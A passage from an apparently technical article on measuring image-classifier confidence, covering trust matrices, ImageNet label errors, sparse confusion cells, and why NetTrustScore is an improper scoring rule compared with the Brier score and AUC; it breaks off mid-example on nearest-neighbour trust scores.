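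Low-confidence errors are easier to catch, because a cut-off on confidence can send them to a person for review. This works well only if the network is more confident in the right answers in the same column. Suppose its confidence averages 0.35 when it calls a water bottle a laptop and 0.90 when it correctly recognises a laptop. A cut-off of 0.6 should then catch most of these errors and send few right answers to the reviewer. If its confidence averages only 0.40 on real laptops, the same cut-off would also send most of the right answers to review. A developer can check this by comparing one minus the off-diagonal cell with the diagonal cell in the same column.

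According to The Next Web, a trustworthy network can have squares off the diagonal as long as they are bright. But brightness doesn't measure how much work the errors create. Five hundred hesitant errors make a square no darker than five do, although someone has to review a hundred times as many photographs.

### Conditional trust densities

Like a trust spectrum coefficient, a cell is an average and can hide very different scores. Conditional trust densities show the spread of the scores, though for a whole class at a time. They split the class's trust density f into a part from right answers and a part from wrong ones:

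f(q) = f_R(q) + f_W(q)

f_R(q) = (1 / Nh) Σ φ((q − Qᵢ) / h), summed over the right answers

f_W(q) = (1 / Nh) Σ φ((q − Qᵢ) / h), summed over the wrong answers

Here φ and h are the bell curve and bandwidth from the trust density, and N is the number of photographs in the class, including both those the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. The area under f_R is therefore the accuracy on that class, and the area under f_W is the error rate.

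In statistics, a conditional density normally has an area of 1. The parts that Hryniowski and colleagues define are not conditional densities in this sense, because each is weighted by its frequency. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead of by N would give a conditional density for the wrong answers. The weighting keeps the frequencies that the trust matrix drops, but when a class has few errors, it makes f_W so low that its shape is hard to see.

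For the example "monitor", grouped by oracle answer, the density of wrong answers has two peaks, and the upper one overlaps the peak of the right answers.

The horizontal axis shows trust, not confidence. A right and a wrong answer with the same trust have the same confidence only when that trust is 0.5, so an error's position in the upper peak doesn't mean a user can't tell it from a right answer.

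Suppose a network classified 50 photographs of monitors as follows.

| Answers | Confidence | Question-answer trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 right | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10 wrong | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 wrong | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Ten of the errors have exactly the same trust values as the right answers, but a cut-off at confidence 0.5 removes all ten and keeps every right answer. The ten errors at the low end of the trust axis, far from the right answers, pass this cut-off. They have higher confidence than the right answers, so any cut-off that removes them also removes all the right answers.

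If the overlap were near 0.5, the errors in the upper peak would be hard to catch as well, because right and wrong answers there would have nearly equal confidence. To see which errors a cut-off can catch, a tester should flip the curve for wrong answers left to right, so that both curves are plotted against confidence. With both exponents at 1, the share of wrong answers at confidence c is then

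f_W(1 − c) / (f_R(c) + f_W(1 − c)).

Because of the frequency weighting, this formula works without further adjustment. But the result applies only to photographs of monitors, not to every image the network classifies as a monitor.

### When the label is the problem

All of this assumes that the oracle answer is correct and is the only correct answer. Both assumptions are doubtful for "monitor". ImageNet also has a class called "screen", and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) lists the two as a questionable pair. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and found that the object in one photograph originally labelled "CRT screen" was also a monitor.

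If two labels are interchangeable, the trust score has a ceiling. Suppose the network recognises the object but can only guess which of the two names the label uses, so it is right half the time. If it always answers with confidence c, its average question-answer trust is

0.5 × c + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5,

whatever the value of c. At c = 0.5, right and wrong answers both score 0.5. At c = 0.9, the right answers score 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.1. A network that is sometimes hesitant and sometimes confident about such photographs would produce two peaks of wrong answers, the upper one overlapping right answers near 0.5. This might explain part of the "monitor" plot, as well as the low scores for "monitor" and "screen" in all four networks that Wong and colleagues tested.

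Photographs that show several objects cause a similar problem. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) describe a photograph labelled "monitor" that also shows a desk, a desktop computer, a keyboard and a mouse. All of these are ImageNet classes, so a network that answers "desk" is counted as wrong. They found that 87% of the photographs of desktop computers also contain a monitor. Someone who recognised every object and named one at random would match the label "desktop computer" only about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks at the time matched it 71% of the time, which suggests that they had learned which object the labels tend to name.

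Some of the errors that Hryniowski and colleagues point out may come from photographs that contain both objects. A water bottle often stands next to a laptop, and an acoustic guitar might be leaning against a rocking chair. In such cases, the network's uncertainty is reasonable and its answer isn't really wrong.

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs should have had several labels. Wrong labels are even more common among a network's apparent errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new labels to check the photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, about a quarter of the validation set. Of these, 28% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 610 errors that ResNet-50 made in the experiment by Wong and colleagues would be errors in the labels. Among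 the photographs that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label.

A dark cell can therefore mean that the network is overconfident or that the labels are wrong. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) uses much the same evidence to look for wrong labels. Its method also builds a table of pairs of classes, but it counts confident disagreements instead of averaging confidence. Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability the network gives that class on photographs labelled with it. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.80, a photograph labelled "dog" counts as a likely cat when the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.80. If several classes pass their thresholds, the method chooses the most probable one. On ImageNet, it estimated that 645 photographs of missiles had the label "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles.

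Only someone who looks at the photographs can tell which explanation is right, and even careful people disagree. Guo compared the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues with the earlier one by Beyer and colleagues and found that, for 86% of the photographs, the two agreed on whether the original label was right.

Testers can merge classes that mean the same thing. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, on the training photographs labelled "laptop". It called 35.8% of them laptops and 44.6% notebook computers. If the two classes were merged, 80.4% of its answers would be right. The tester should also add the softmax shares of the two classes. If a network gives "notebook" 0.45 and "laptop" 0.40 for a photograph labelled "laptop", merging raises its question-answer trust from 0.55 to 0.85.

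In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) list the pairs of ImageNet classes they treat as equal, such as laptop and notebook or sunglass and sunglasses. Monitor and screen are not on the list, and merging them would be hard to justify, since Volkov and colleagues note that not every CRT screen is a monitor.

A tester can crop photographs that show several objects. Volkov and colleagues produced 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one labelled object, so each crop has a clear row in the matrix. The networks they tested scored about 10 to 14 percentage points lower on the crops than on whole photographs, so a trust matrix built from crops would describe a somewhat harder task.

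### Rare errors can look worse than common ones

Suppose a network makes one kind of mistake once, with confidence 0.95, and another kind forty times, with a mean confidence of 0.60. The trust matrix gives the first kind a score of 0.05 and the second a score of 0.40. A developer who starts with the cell with the lowest trust will work on the mistake that happened only once.

The developer should investigate the single mistake first if it could injure someone and a reviewer would catch the other forty. But the cell's colour doesn't show whether this is the case, because it reflects neither how often the mistake occurs nor how much harm it does.

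A single dark cell isn't good evidence of overconfidence either, because even a perfectly calibrated network makes some confident errors. To detect overconfidence, a tester also has to count the correct answers given with the same confidence, which are in other cells of the matrix.

### Empty and thinly filled cells

With K classes, the matrix has K diagonal cells and K(K − 1) off-diagonal cells, so the number of possible kinds of mistake grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. Only errors fill the off-diagonal cells, and ResNet-50 made only about 610 on the 2,500 test photographs. Neither paper gives the number of classes, but for any K these errors could fill at most about 610/(K(K − 1)) of the off-diagonal cells.

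| Classes | Off-diagonal cells | Largest share that 610 errors can fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 100% |
| 50 | 2,450 | 25% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.06% |

ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so 2,500 would be the complete set for 50 classes. If 610 errors fell at random into the 2,450 off-diagonal cells of a 50-class matrix, about 78% of those cells would be empty, and 88% of the rest would contain a single error. Networks confuse some pairs of classes far more often than others, so in practice a few cells would hold many errors and even more would be empty. The diagonal cells have much more data, averaging about 38 correct answers each.

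Enlarging the test set fills the off-diagonal cells only slowly. At ResNet-50's error rate, it would take about 100,000 photographs to average ten errors per off-diagonal cell with 50 classes, and about 41 million with 1,000 classes.

An empty cell has no average, so it is better to leave it blank or give it a colour of its own. Colouring it as 0 would make a mistake that never happened look like the worst possible one, and colouring it as 1 would make it look like a success.

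Many empty cells are a good sign. Northcutt and colleagues define sparsity as the share of off-diagonal cells that are zero in their table of label errors, and expect it to be high in real data. A missile might easily be labeled "projectile", but hardly ever "wool" or "wine". A network's mistakes probably follow the same pattern. Still, an empty cell doesn't prove the mistake can't happen. If a network calls none of 50 switches a street sign, the true rate of that mistake could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

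### Adding what the matrix leaves out

The simplest remedy is to print the number of questions in each cell next to its score. A tester can also add an interval, using the same Hoeffding margin as for NetTrustScore earlier. For a cell with forty errors the margin is 0.21, so the true value behind a score of 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.61. For a single error the margin is larger than the whole scale. A margin of 0.1 requires 185 errors in one cell.

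Another option is to add up confidence instead of averaging it. *Beyond ECE* (2026) proposes confidence-weighted versions of the counts in a confusion matrix, and shows that the usual relations between those counts still hold. In the cat, dog and rabbit example, the total confidence is 6 × 0.70 = 4.2 for dogs classified as cats and only 0.95 for cats classified as rabbits, so the more common mistake now has the larger total.

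The same sums give a confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the total confidence in right answers divided by the total confidence in all answers. For this classifier it is 71.2 / 82.25 = 0.87, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 0.82. The weighted accuracy is higher because the network is more confident on average when it is right.

Data from the rest of the matrix can also improve the estimates for cells with few examples. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) estimates confusion matrices for human judges and reports a standard deviation for each cell. The cell estimates varied much less with Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards a common pattern. A simple version for a trust matrix would add ten imaginary errors to each off-diagonal cell, all with the network's average trust for wrong answers, which is 0.435 for ResNet-50.

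| Measure | One error at confidence 0.95 | Forty errors at mean confidence 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust matrix cell | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval (Hoeffding) | 0 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| Total confidence | 0.95 | 24 |
| Cell after shrinkage | 0.40 | 0.41 |

After shrinkage the two cells look almost the same, which is fair because one error is weak evidence. The number ten is a choice, though, and a larger one would hide even well-supported differences between cells. A developer would also want a separate list of the most confident errors, because shrinkage hides them.

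With many classes, it makes sense to start with a coarser matrix. Volkov and colleagues sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes to make the annotators' work easier. A matrix of these groups would have 9,312 off-diagonal cells instead of 999,000. Mistakes between related classes, such as two breeds of terrier, would fall on the diagonal of the coarse matrix, so each group would need its own smaller matrix to show them.

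Testers who mainly want to know how often a network makes each mistake can build a "soft" confusion matrix from all its softmax probabilities instead of just its answers. A photograph of a dog that gets 0.844 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "rabbit" adds those values to the matching cells in the "dog" row, so even rare mistakes get some data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) tested this method on an artificial two-class problem where the true error rates were known. With few samples, its estimates were closer to the true rates than those from ordinary counting. But they may never reach the true rates as data increases, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

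## Whether a higher score means a more reliable network

Wong and colleagues interpret NetTrustScore, the average question-answer trust over a test set, as a measure of how well placed a network's confidence is. They recommend it for quickly identifying networks that might be fit for deployment. For this to work, a network whose confidence matches its chance of being right should score higher than the same network with exaggerated confidence, but it often scores lower.

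### What a fair score for confidence has to do

With both exponents at 1, NetTrustScore has a simple form. Let r be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every answer's score is then one minus the gap between r and its confidence C, so

NetTrustScore = 1 − (1 / N) Σᵢ |rᵢ − Cᵢ|.

In words, it is one minus the mean absolute gap between confidence and correctness.

Weather forecasters faced the problem with such scores long ago. A forecaster whose pay depends on a score may do better by announcing a chance of rain that she doesn't believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt to design a score that forecasters couldn't improve by misreporting their beliefs.

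A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it through expected scores. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p. The rule is proper if stating p gives her an expected score at least as high as stating any other probability, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives her a lower expected score.

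Developers choose between networks, training methods and settings by comparing scores. If exaggerated confidence raises the score, they will tend to choose options that produce it. Here, a confidence is called honest if it equals the probability that the answer is right.

### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the network gives it confidence c. Its expected question-answer trust is

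p × c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)c.

This is a straight line in c. When p is above one half, the line slopes upwards, so the best confidence is 1. When p is below one half, it slopes downwards, so the best confidence is 0. Honest confidence, c = p, is the unique best choice only when p is 0 or 1.

Squaring the gap changes this. The expected squared gap is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

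The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c = p. The mean squared gap is called the Brier score, and lower values are better. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) reaches the same minimum by setting the derivative to zero. The table gives the expected scores for an answer that is right with probability 0.7.

| Confidence | Question-answer trust | One minus the squared gap |
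| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Statisticians knew about this flaw well before 2020. With two classes, question-answer trust is the probability the network assigned to the correct class, which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score. They point out that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

Even with this flaw, full confidence in every answer doesn't always give the best score. If ResNet-50 had given every answer confidence 1 in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, its NetTrustScore would have fallen from 0.776 to its accuracy, 0.756. Many of its low-confidence answers were presumably more likely wrong than right, and lowering the confidence of such answers further improves the score. A network can therefore raise its score by exaggerating in both directions, moving confidences above 0.5 up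 and those below 0.5 down. In a two-class task only the upward direction matters, because the confidence in the chosen class is at least 0.5.

With many classes, a network can raise its score even further by also changing its answer. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes is 99% sure that a photograph shows a teapot. If it answers "teapot" with full certainty, its expected trust is 0.99. If it instead spreads its confidence almost evenly across the classes, with slightly more on one that is certainly wrong, its answer is wrong but has a confidence of only about 0.001, so its trust is 0.999.

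### Four networks with the same accuracy

The three invented networks from the discussion of calibration each got 15 of 20 answers right. A fourth network, D, gives the same answers as network A but with confidence 0.99 instead of 0.75.

| Network | ECE (0 is best) | AUC (1 is best) | NetTrustScore | One minus the Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: all answers at 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.813 |
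| B: right at 0.99, wrong at 0.90 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.768 | 0.797 |
| C: mixed, at 0.9 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.670 | 0.835 |
| D: all answers at 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.755 |

Network D has a higher NetTrustScore than network C (0.745 to 0.670). But C has the same accuracy, perfect calibration and better ranking quality, so D's confidence is not better placed in any respect. A higher NetTrustScore therefore does not always mean better-placed confidence.

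Among calibrated networks, however, the claim holds. A calibrated confidence of p has an expected absolute gap of 2p(1 − p), twice its expected squared gap. Brehmer and Gneiting (2019) mention this link in *Properization* and credit it to the statistician Matthew Parry. NetTrustScore and the Brier score therefore always rank two perfectly calibrated networks in the same order. For example, network C does better than network A on both scores. The ordering can be wrong only when a network is miscalibrated, and NetTrustScore does not show whether one is.

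### Changing the exponents does not help

With other values of the exponents α and β, the expected trust becomes

p × c^α + (1 − p)(1 − c)^β.

For the honest confidence to be the best one, the slope of this expression must be zero at c = p. Differentiating and substituting gives the condition

α × p^α = β × (1 − p)^β.

No pair of positive exponents makes the score proper, because a proper score would need this equation to hold for every p between 0 and 1. As p rises from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to α and the right side falls from β to 0, so the two sides are equal at only one value of p.

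Raising β, which Wong and colleagues suggest for clinical use to discourage overconfidence, increases the advantage of overconfidence over honest reporting. When both exponents are at least 1, the graph of expected trust against confidence is either straight or bends upwards, so its highest point is at one of the ends. Expected trust is p at full certainty and 1 − p at zero confidence, whatever the exponents. For p = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 2 therefore leaves expected trust at 0.70 for full certainty but lowers it from 0.58 to 0.517 for reporting a confidence of 0.7.

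Exponents below 1 lead to less exaggerated confidence. With both at 0.5, the best confidence for p = 0.7 is 0.84, and with both at 0.1 it is 0.72. As the exponents shrink towards zero, the best confidence approaches p, but every score also approaches 1, so the differences between networks' scores almost vanish.

The remedy is to put the exponent on the gap instead, as the Brier score does. Brehmer and Gneiting worked out the best report for such scores while studying forecasts of continuous quantities. If the penalty is |r − C|^γ with γ above 1, the best confidence c satisfies

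c / (1 − c) = (p / (1 − p))^(1 / (γ − 1)).

For p = 0.7, this gives 0.84 when γ is 1.5, 0.70 when γ is 2 and 0.60 when γ is 3. Reporting the true probability is best only when γ is 2. A smaller exponent favours overstating it, and a larger one favours understating it.

### The proper counterpart of the linear score

Brehmer and Gneiting also show how to turn many improper scores into proper ones. Their method replaces each stated probability with the one that would score best on average if the stated probability were correct, then applies the original score. Exaggerating gains nothing because the method already makes any exaggeration that would improve the score.

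Applied to the absolute gap, the method rounds every probability of one half or more up to 1 and every lower one down to 0. The penalty is then 0 if the rounded forecast was right and 1 if it was wrong, and its average is the plain error rate. For a two-class network, the proper counterpart of NetTrustScore is therefore accuracy. (With more classes there is a small complication, since a wrong answer with confidence below one half counts as a success. The forecast in question is that the answer is right, and the rounding has turned it into a forecast that the answer is wrong.)

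This repair removes what the trust score was supposed to add. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which side of the cut-off a probability falls, so confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Exaggerating confidence therefore gives the same error rate as reporting it honestly.

### U-trustworthiness and a direct test

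Vashistha and Farahi tested NetTrustScore against their own standard, U-trustworthiness, which is based on the decisions people make with a model's output. A utility function assigns a value to each combination of decision and outcome, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. For each utility function, the user picks the cut-off with the highest expected utility and records that utility. A model is U-trustworthy for a family of utility functions if no other model can achieve a higher expected utility on any of them.

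The natural benchmark is the Bayes classifier, an ideal model that assigns each case its true probability. No model can achieve more utility, and any model that ranks the cases in the same order achieves just as much, by the ranking theorem.

Their simulation used 400 artificial data sets of 15,000 cases each. Every case had three normally distributed inputs, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and belonged to the positive class with probability

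sigmoid(0.5X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. They compared three classifiers. One was the Bayes classifier, which used this formula exactly. Another added 1 inside the brackets, which keeps the order of the cases but overstates every probability, turning 0.5 into 0.73. The third left out X₃, and they treated it as calibrated.

Although the first two classifiers had similar maximum utility, NetTrustScore ranked the one with overstated probabilities first, ahead of the Bayes classifier. Vashistha and Farahi observe that a developer who relied on this score would conclude that making the ideal model's probabilities wrong could improve it.

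The algebra supports the general lesson but doesn't reproduce this ranking. If the inputs average zero and both exponents are 1, adding 1 inside the brackets should slightly lower the expected NetTrustScore, so the simulation probably used other settings. Doubling the number inside the brackets would be a more reliable way to beat the Bayes classifier. With a cut-off of 0.5, every answer stays the same, but a confidence of 0.7 becomes 0.84, and expected trust rises in every case that isn't exactly balanced.

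The next experiment used real data from 48,660 households in the 2019 American Housing Survey to predict whether a household owned its home, based on details such as income, age and education. It compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Utility here is the share of correct decisions at the best cut-off.

| Measure | Random forest | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours |
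| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum utility | 0.744 ± 0.004 | 0.739 ± 0.004 | 0.735 ± 0.004 |
| AUC | 0.797 ± 0.003 | 0.788 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.003 |
| NetTrustScore | 0.580 ± 0.001 | 0.591 ± 0.002 | 0.598 ± 0.002 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.182 ± 0.001 | 0.177 ± 0.002 | 0.180 ± 0.002 |
| Accuracy | 0.731 ± 0.005 | 0.736 ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.004 |

AUC ranks the three models in order of utility, while NetTrustScore ranks them in reverse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the utility margins of the random forest and logistic regression overlap, and those of the random forest and nearest neighbours nearly do. Three models also have only six possible orders, so a complete reversal could easily be a coincidence.

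The NetTrustScores are also lower than the plain formula would give. A perfectly calibrated two-class model with a Brier score of 0.177 would have a NetTrustScore of 1 − 2 × 0.177 = 0.646, well above the 0.591 for logistic regression. Different exponents or class weights could explain the difference. The derivation, which holds for any data, is therefore a stronger argument against the score than this experiment.

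### AUC or the Brier score?

Vashistha and Farahi conclude that developers should choose models by AUC. They prove that a two-class model has the same AUC as the Bayes classifier if and only if it ranks the cases properly. In further tests, the random forest stayed ahead of logistic regression when they varied the costs of the two kinds of error. They also used AUC to choose the number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Choosing by AUC gave 200 neighbours and choosing by accuracy gave 150. The version with 200 had the higher utility, even when the costs depended on the householder's age.

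The theorem covers fewer cases than the recommendation. It applies only to models that match the best possible AUC, which is unknown for real data, as the paper acknowledges. It doesn't guarantee anything about two models that fall short of that AUC. The one with the higher AUC can still be worse at the cut-off a user needs, because ROC curves can cross.

A model can also be U-trustworthy without a high AUC. Vashistha and Farahi show that this is possible when the model ranks cases properly within each of two groups but not across them, as long as the user knows the groups and can set a separate cut-off for each. The AUC over all cases would understate the value of such a model. Their results are for two-class tasks, so they don't show how to compare networks on a task like ImageNet.

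Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, also judge metrics by the decisions they lead to, but mostly prefer the Brier score. They recommend AUC when a fixed number of cases can be chosen, as when a hospital allocates a limited number of intensive-care beds, because only the order of the cases matters then. When each decision is independent of the others and the best cut-off varies or is uncertain, they recommend the Brier score or the related log loss.

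The disagreement comes from how the user chooses the cut-off. Vashistha and Farahi let the user find it by testing, whereas Flores and colleagues assume the user calculates it from the costs and treats the model's score as a probability.

Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 0.9 and a miss as a loss of 0.1, so that a user should act only if the probability exceeds 0.9. For a case with a true probability of 0.7, holding back loses 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 on average, while acting loses 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A user who sees the true probability will hold back, but one who sees 0.99 will act and lose almost four times as much on average. Exaggerating probabilities in this way raises NetTrustScore, and it leaves AUC unchanged if the cases stay in the same order.

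The Brier score does reflect this harm. Flores and colleagues explain an older result that the score is, up to a constant factor, the loss averaged equally over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. Critics in medicine object that this includes cut-offs no doctor would use. In response, Flores and colleagues derive a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision.

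Network B in the earlier table has a perfect AUC but a worse Brier score than network A, because its wrong answers have confidence 0.90. This makes B dangerous for a user who reads 0.90 as a 90% chance of being correct.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that even proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Log loss, for instance, is −log C for a right answer and −log(1 − C) for a wrong one. The loss for a wrong answer is 2.3 at confidence 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99, whereas the squared gap grows only from 0.81 to 0.98. A developer who worries most about very confident errors can use log loss to give them the emphasis that a larger β fails to provide. However, a single wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the total infinite.

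Research outside the trust literature also neglects proper scores. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated two-class models used accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score. Developers routinely train networks by minimising log loss, a strictly proper score, and then choose between the trained networks using a measure that isn't strictly proper.

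### Three replies on behalf of the trust scores

Wong and colleagues point out that a tester can replace the raw softmax output with other measures of confidence, including calibrated ones. Calibration alone can make a good network look worse. If a network gives confidence 0.9 to answers that are right 70% of the time, those answers have an average trust of 0.66, which falls to 0.58 after perfect calibration. But if the tester calibrates every network before comparing them, NetTrustScore and the Brier score will approximately agree. The reply therefore works if every network is calibrated first, and the tester should then check the calibration on separate data and report it.

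Another reply is that the scores are meant for diagnosis. Hryniowski and colleagues use the trust matrix to find overconfident mistakes, and call low-trust cells off the diagonal "prime targets for additional data collection". Whether the score is proper hardly matters for this use, because each of those cells only reflects how confident the network was when it made one kind of mistake.

The trust spectrum is less safe because it combines the scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose a network is right about 70% of hammers and 70% of teapots, with confidence 0.70 on every hammer and 0.99 on every teapot. Hammers score 0.58 and teapots 0.70, so a developer looking for problems will start with the hammers, even though the network's confidence on them matches its accuracy. Splitting the scores by correctness reveals the overconfidence on teapots, since wrong answers score 0.30 for hammers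 and 0.01 for teapots.

Researchers have also used the scores for more than diagnosing networks, as Wong and colleagues intended. *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022) uses them to compare its network's trustworthiness with that of rival classifiers. In *Performance or Trust?* (2021), He, Xi and colleagues, including Wong, report a trust score alongside performance for networks that screen chest X-rays for COVID-19. They trained some of them with a loss based on AUC instead of log loss. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so stretching them towards 0 and 1 leaves it unchanged and can raise the trust score. High values on both therefore don't establish that a network's confidence is well calibrated.

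*Deep Learning for Video-Based Assessment of Endotracheal Intubation Skills* (2024) goes furthest, treating a two-class model as more reliable the further its softmax outputs are from 0.5. It reports NetTrustScores of 0.985 and 0.979 for correctly identified cases of the two classes. With both exponents set to 1, these scores are the model's average confidence in its correct answers, so they don't depend on how many errors it made.

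The score can depend on how the network's outputs are rescaled. *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2022) tunes the cut-off on validation data and then rescales the outputs so that negative predictions lie between 0 and 0.5. If the cut-off is 0.2 and the rescaling is linear, an output of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Confidence in the negative answer then drops from 0.90 to 0.75, although neither the network nor its answer has changed.

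The last reply is that the useful parts of the method can survive without the linear formula. The trust density, spectrum and matrix are all ways to arrange scores for single answers, and they work with any such score. The obvious substitute is one minus the squared gap:

Q = 1 − (1 − C)² if the answer is right

Q = 1 − C² if the answer is wrong

For two classes this is enough. With more classes it still allows the trick of choosing a hopeless answer with very low confidence, which now scores almost exactly 1. Using all of the softmax shares closes the gap. Let pⱼ be the share of class j, and let δⱼ be 1 for the oracle answer and 0 for every other class. The score is then

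Q = 1 − ½ Σⱼ (δⱼ − pⱼ)².

This is the general form of the Brier score, reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gneiting and Raftery list the Brier score among the strictly proper scores. The photograph with shares of 0.844 for "cat", 0.114 for "dog" and 0.042 for "rabbit" scores 0.98 if the label is "cat" and 0.25 if it is "dog", compared with 0.844 and 0.156 under question-answer trust. A network that spreads its confidence evenly over 1,000 classes scores 0.50, while one that is always right with confidence 0.60 scores at least 0.84.

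When averaging scores across classes, a tester must weight each class by its frequency in the test set, because weights that depend on the outcome make even a proper score improper. Under Brehmer and Gneiting's general rule, the best report is then each class's true probability multiplied by the weight on a photograph of that class, rescaled to sum to one. If half of all photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% rabbits, the honest report for a photograph too blurred to identify is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the classes are weighted equally, each photograph's weight is inversely proportional to its class's frequency, and the best report is one third for each class.

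For the same reason, a single row or cell of the matrix can't test whether the network reports its confidence honestly. Every photograph in the row for dogs shows a dog, so the ideal report there is always full certainty in "dog". The guarantee applies to the average over the whole test set, and the rows and cells only help locate what lowered that average.

### NetTrustScore as a target

An improper score is most harmful when someone optimises it. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* points out that a classifier trained on an improper score can fail to learn the true probabilities even with unlimited data. A two-class network trained to maximise NetTrustScore would move towards confidence 1 in every answer, and more data would make it more confident still.

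*Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models* (Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that retrains an image classifier while it is in use, with some help from a person. The system's stated reward is NetTrustScore. Because NetTrustScore needs labels, the Checker, a program that looks for suspicious predictions, uses the nearest-neighbour trust score of Jiang and colleagues instead. It flags a prediction as overconfident if the confidence is between 0.65 and 0.95 and the nearest-neighbour score is below 1, which means that another class is closer to the input than the predicted one.

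A person then labels some of the flagged images. A second program, the Improver, makes slanted copies of them and retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset. In live use, a third program would replace the old classifier if, for example, the new one had a higher trust score.

The tests used handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, some with added noise or altered contrast. In each of 20 rounds, the classifier was retrained with 15 newly labelled images, either ones the system had flagged or, for comparison, ones chosen at random. Accuracy and NetTrustScore rose with both methods, but more with the flagged images. One class of clothing kept a low trust score with either method.

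The results show that the system improved the classifier, but not that NetTrustScore was a good target. The programs followed fixed rules and did not learn to raise the reward, so the experiment was a weak test of whether the score stays reliable when a system is optimized to raise it. Higher accuracy alone would have raised NetTrustScore, and without a calibration measure we can't tell whether the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Only the system's own images came with slanted copies, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the copies.

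Stronger optimisation would expose a weakness in the design. The Checker treats every prediction with confidence above 0.95 as trustworthy, and NetTrustScore tends to rise with confidence wherever most answers are right, whether or not the classes are weighted equally. If retraining raises the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.97, along with that of many right answers, the average trust rises and the new classifier qualifies to replace the old one, but the Checker no longer sends the wrong answer to a person.

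## Scores that can be computed before the right answer is known

Users can't rely on question-answer trust to decide whether to accept a new answer, because calculating it requires the oracle answer. A score for making that decision can use the photograph, the network's internal values and labelled examples collected earlier. It needs good ranking quality. The network's confidence already has some ranking quality and requires no extra computation, so another score is worth using only if it ranks answers better.

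### The nearest-neighbour trust score

Jiang and colleagues check the network's answer against the labelled examples closest to the input. They begin by discarding outliers. For each training example they measure the distance to its kth nearest neighbour in the same class, with k = 10 in their experiments, and remove the fraction α of the class with the largest distances. The remaining examples form the dense core of the class. For a new input, they measure the distance to the nearest core example of each class and calculate

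trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

A score below 1 is a warning, because some other class is closer.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by two measurements, and the training set has five animals of each kind.

| Class | Typical animals | Odd one out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2) | (6, 5) |
| Dog | (6, 6), (6, 7), (7, 6), (7, 7) | (9, 9) |

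With so few examples, we can filter by the distance to the single nearest neighbour. This distance is 1 for every typical animal, 5 for the odd cat and 2.83 for the odd dog. Setting α to 0.2 removes one animal in five, including both odd ones.

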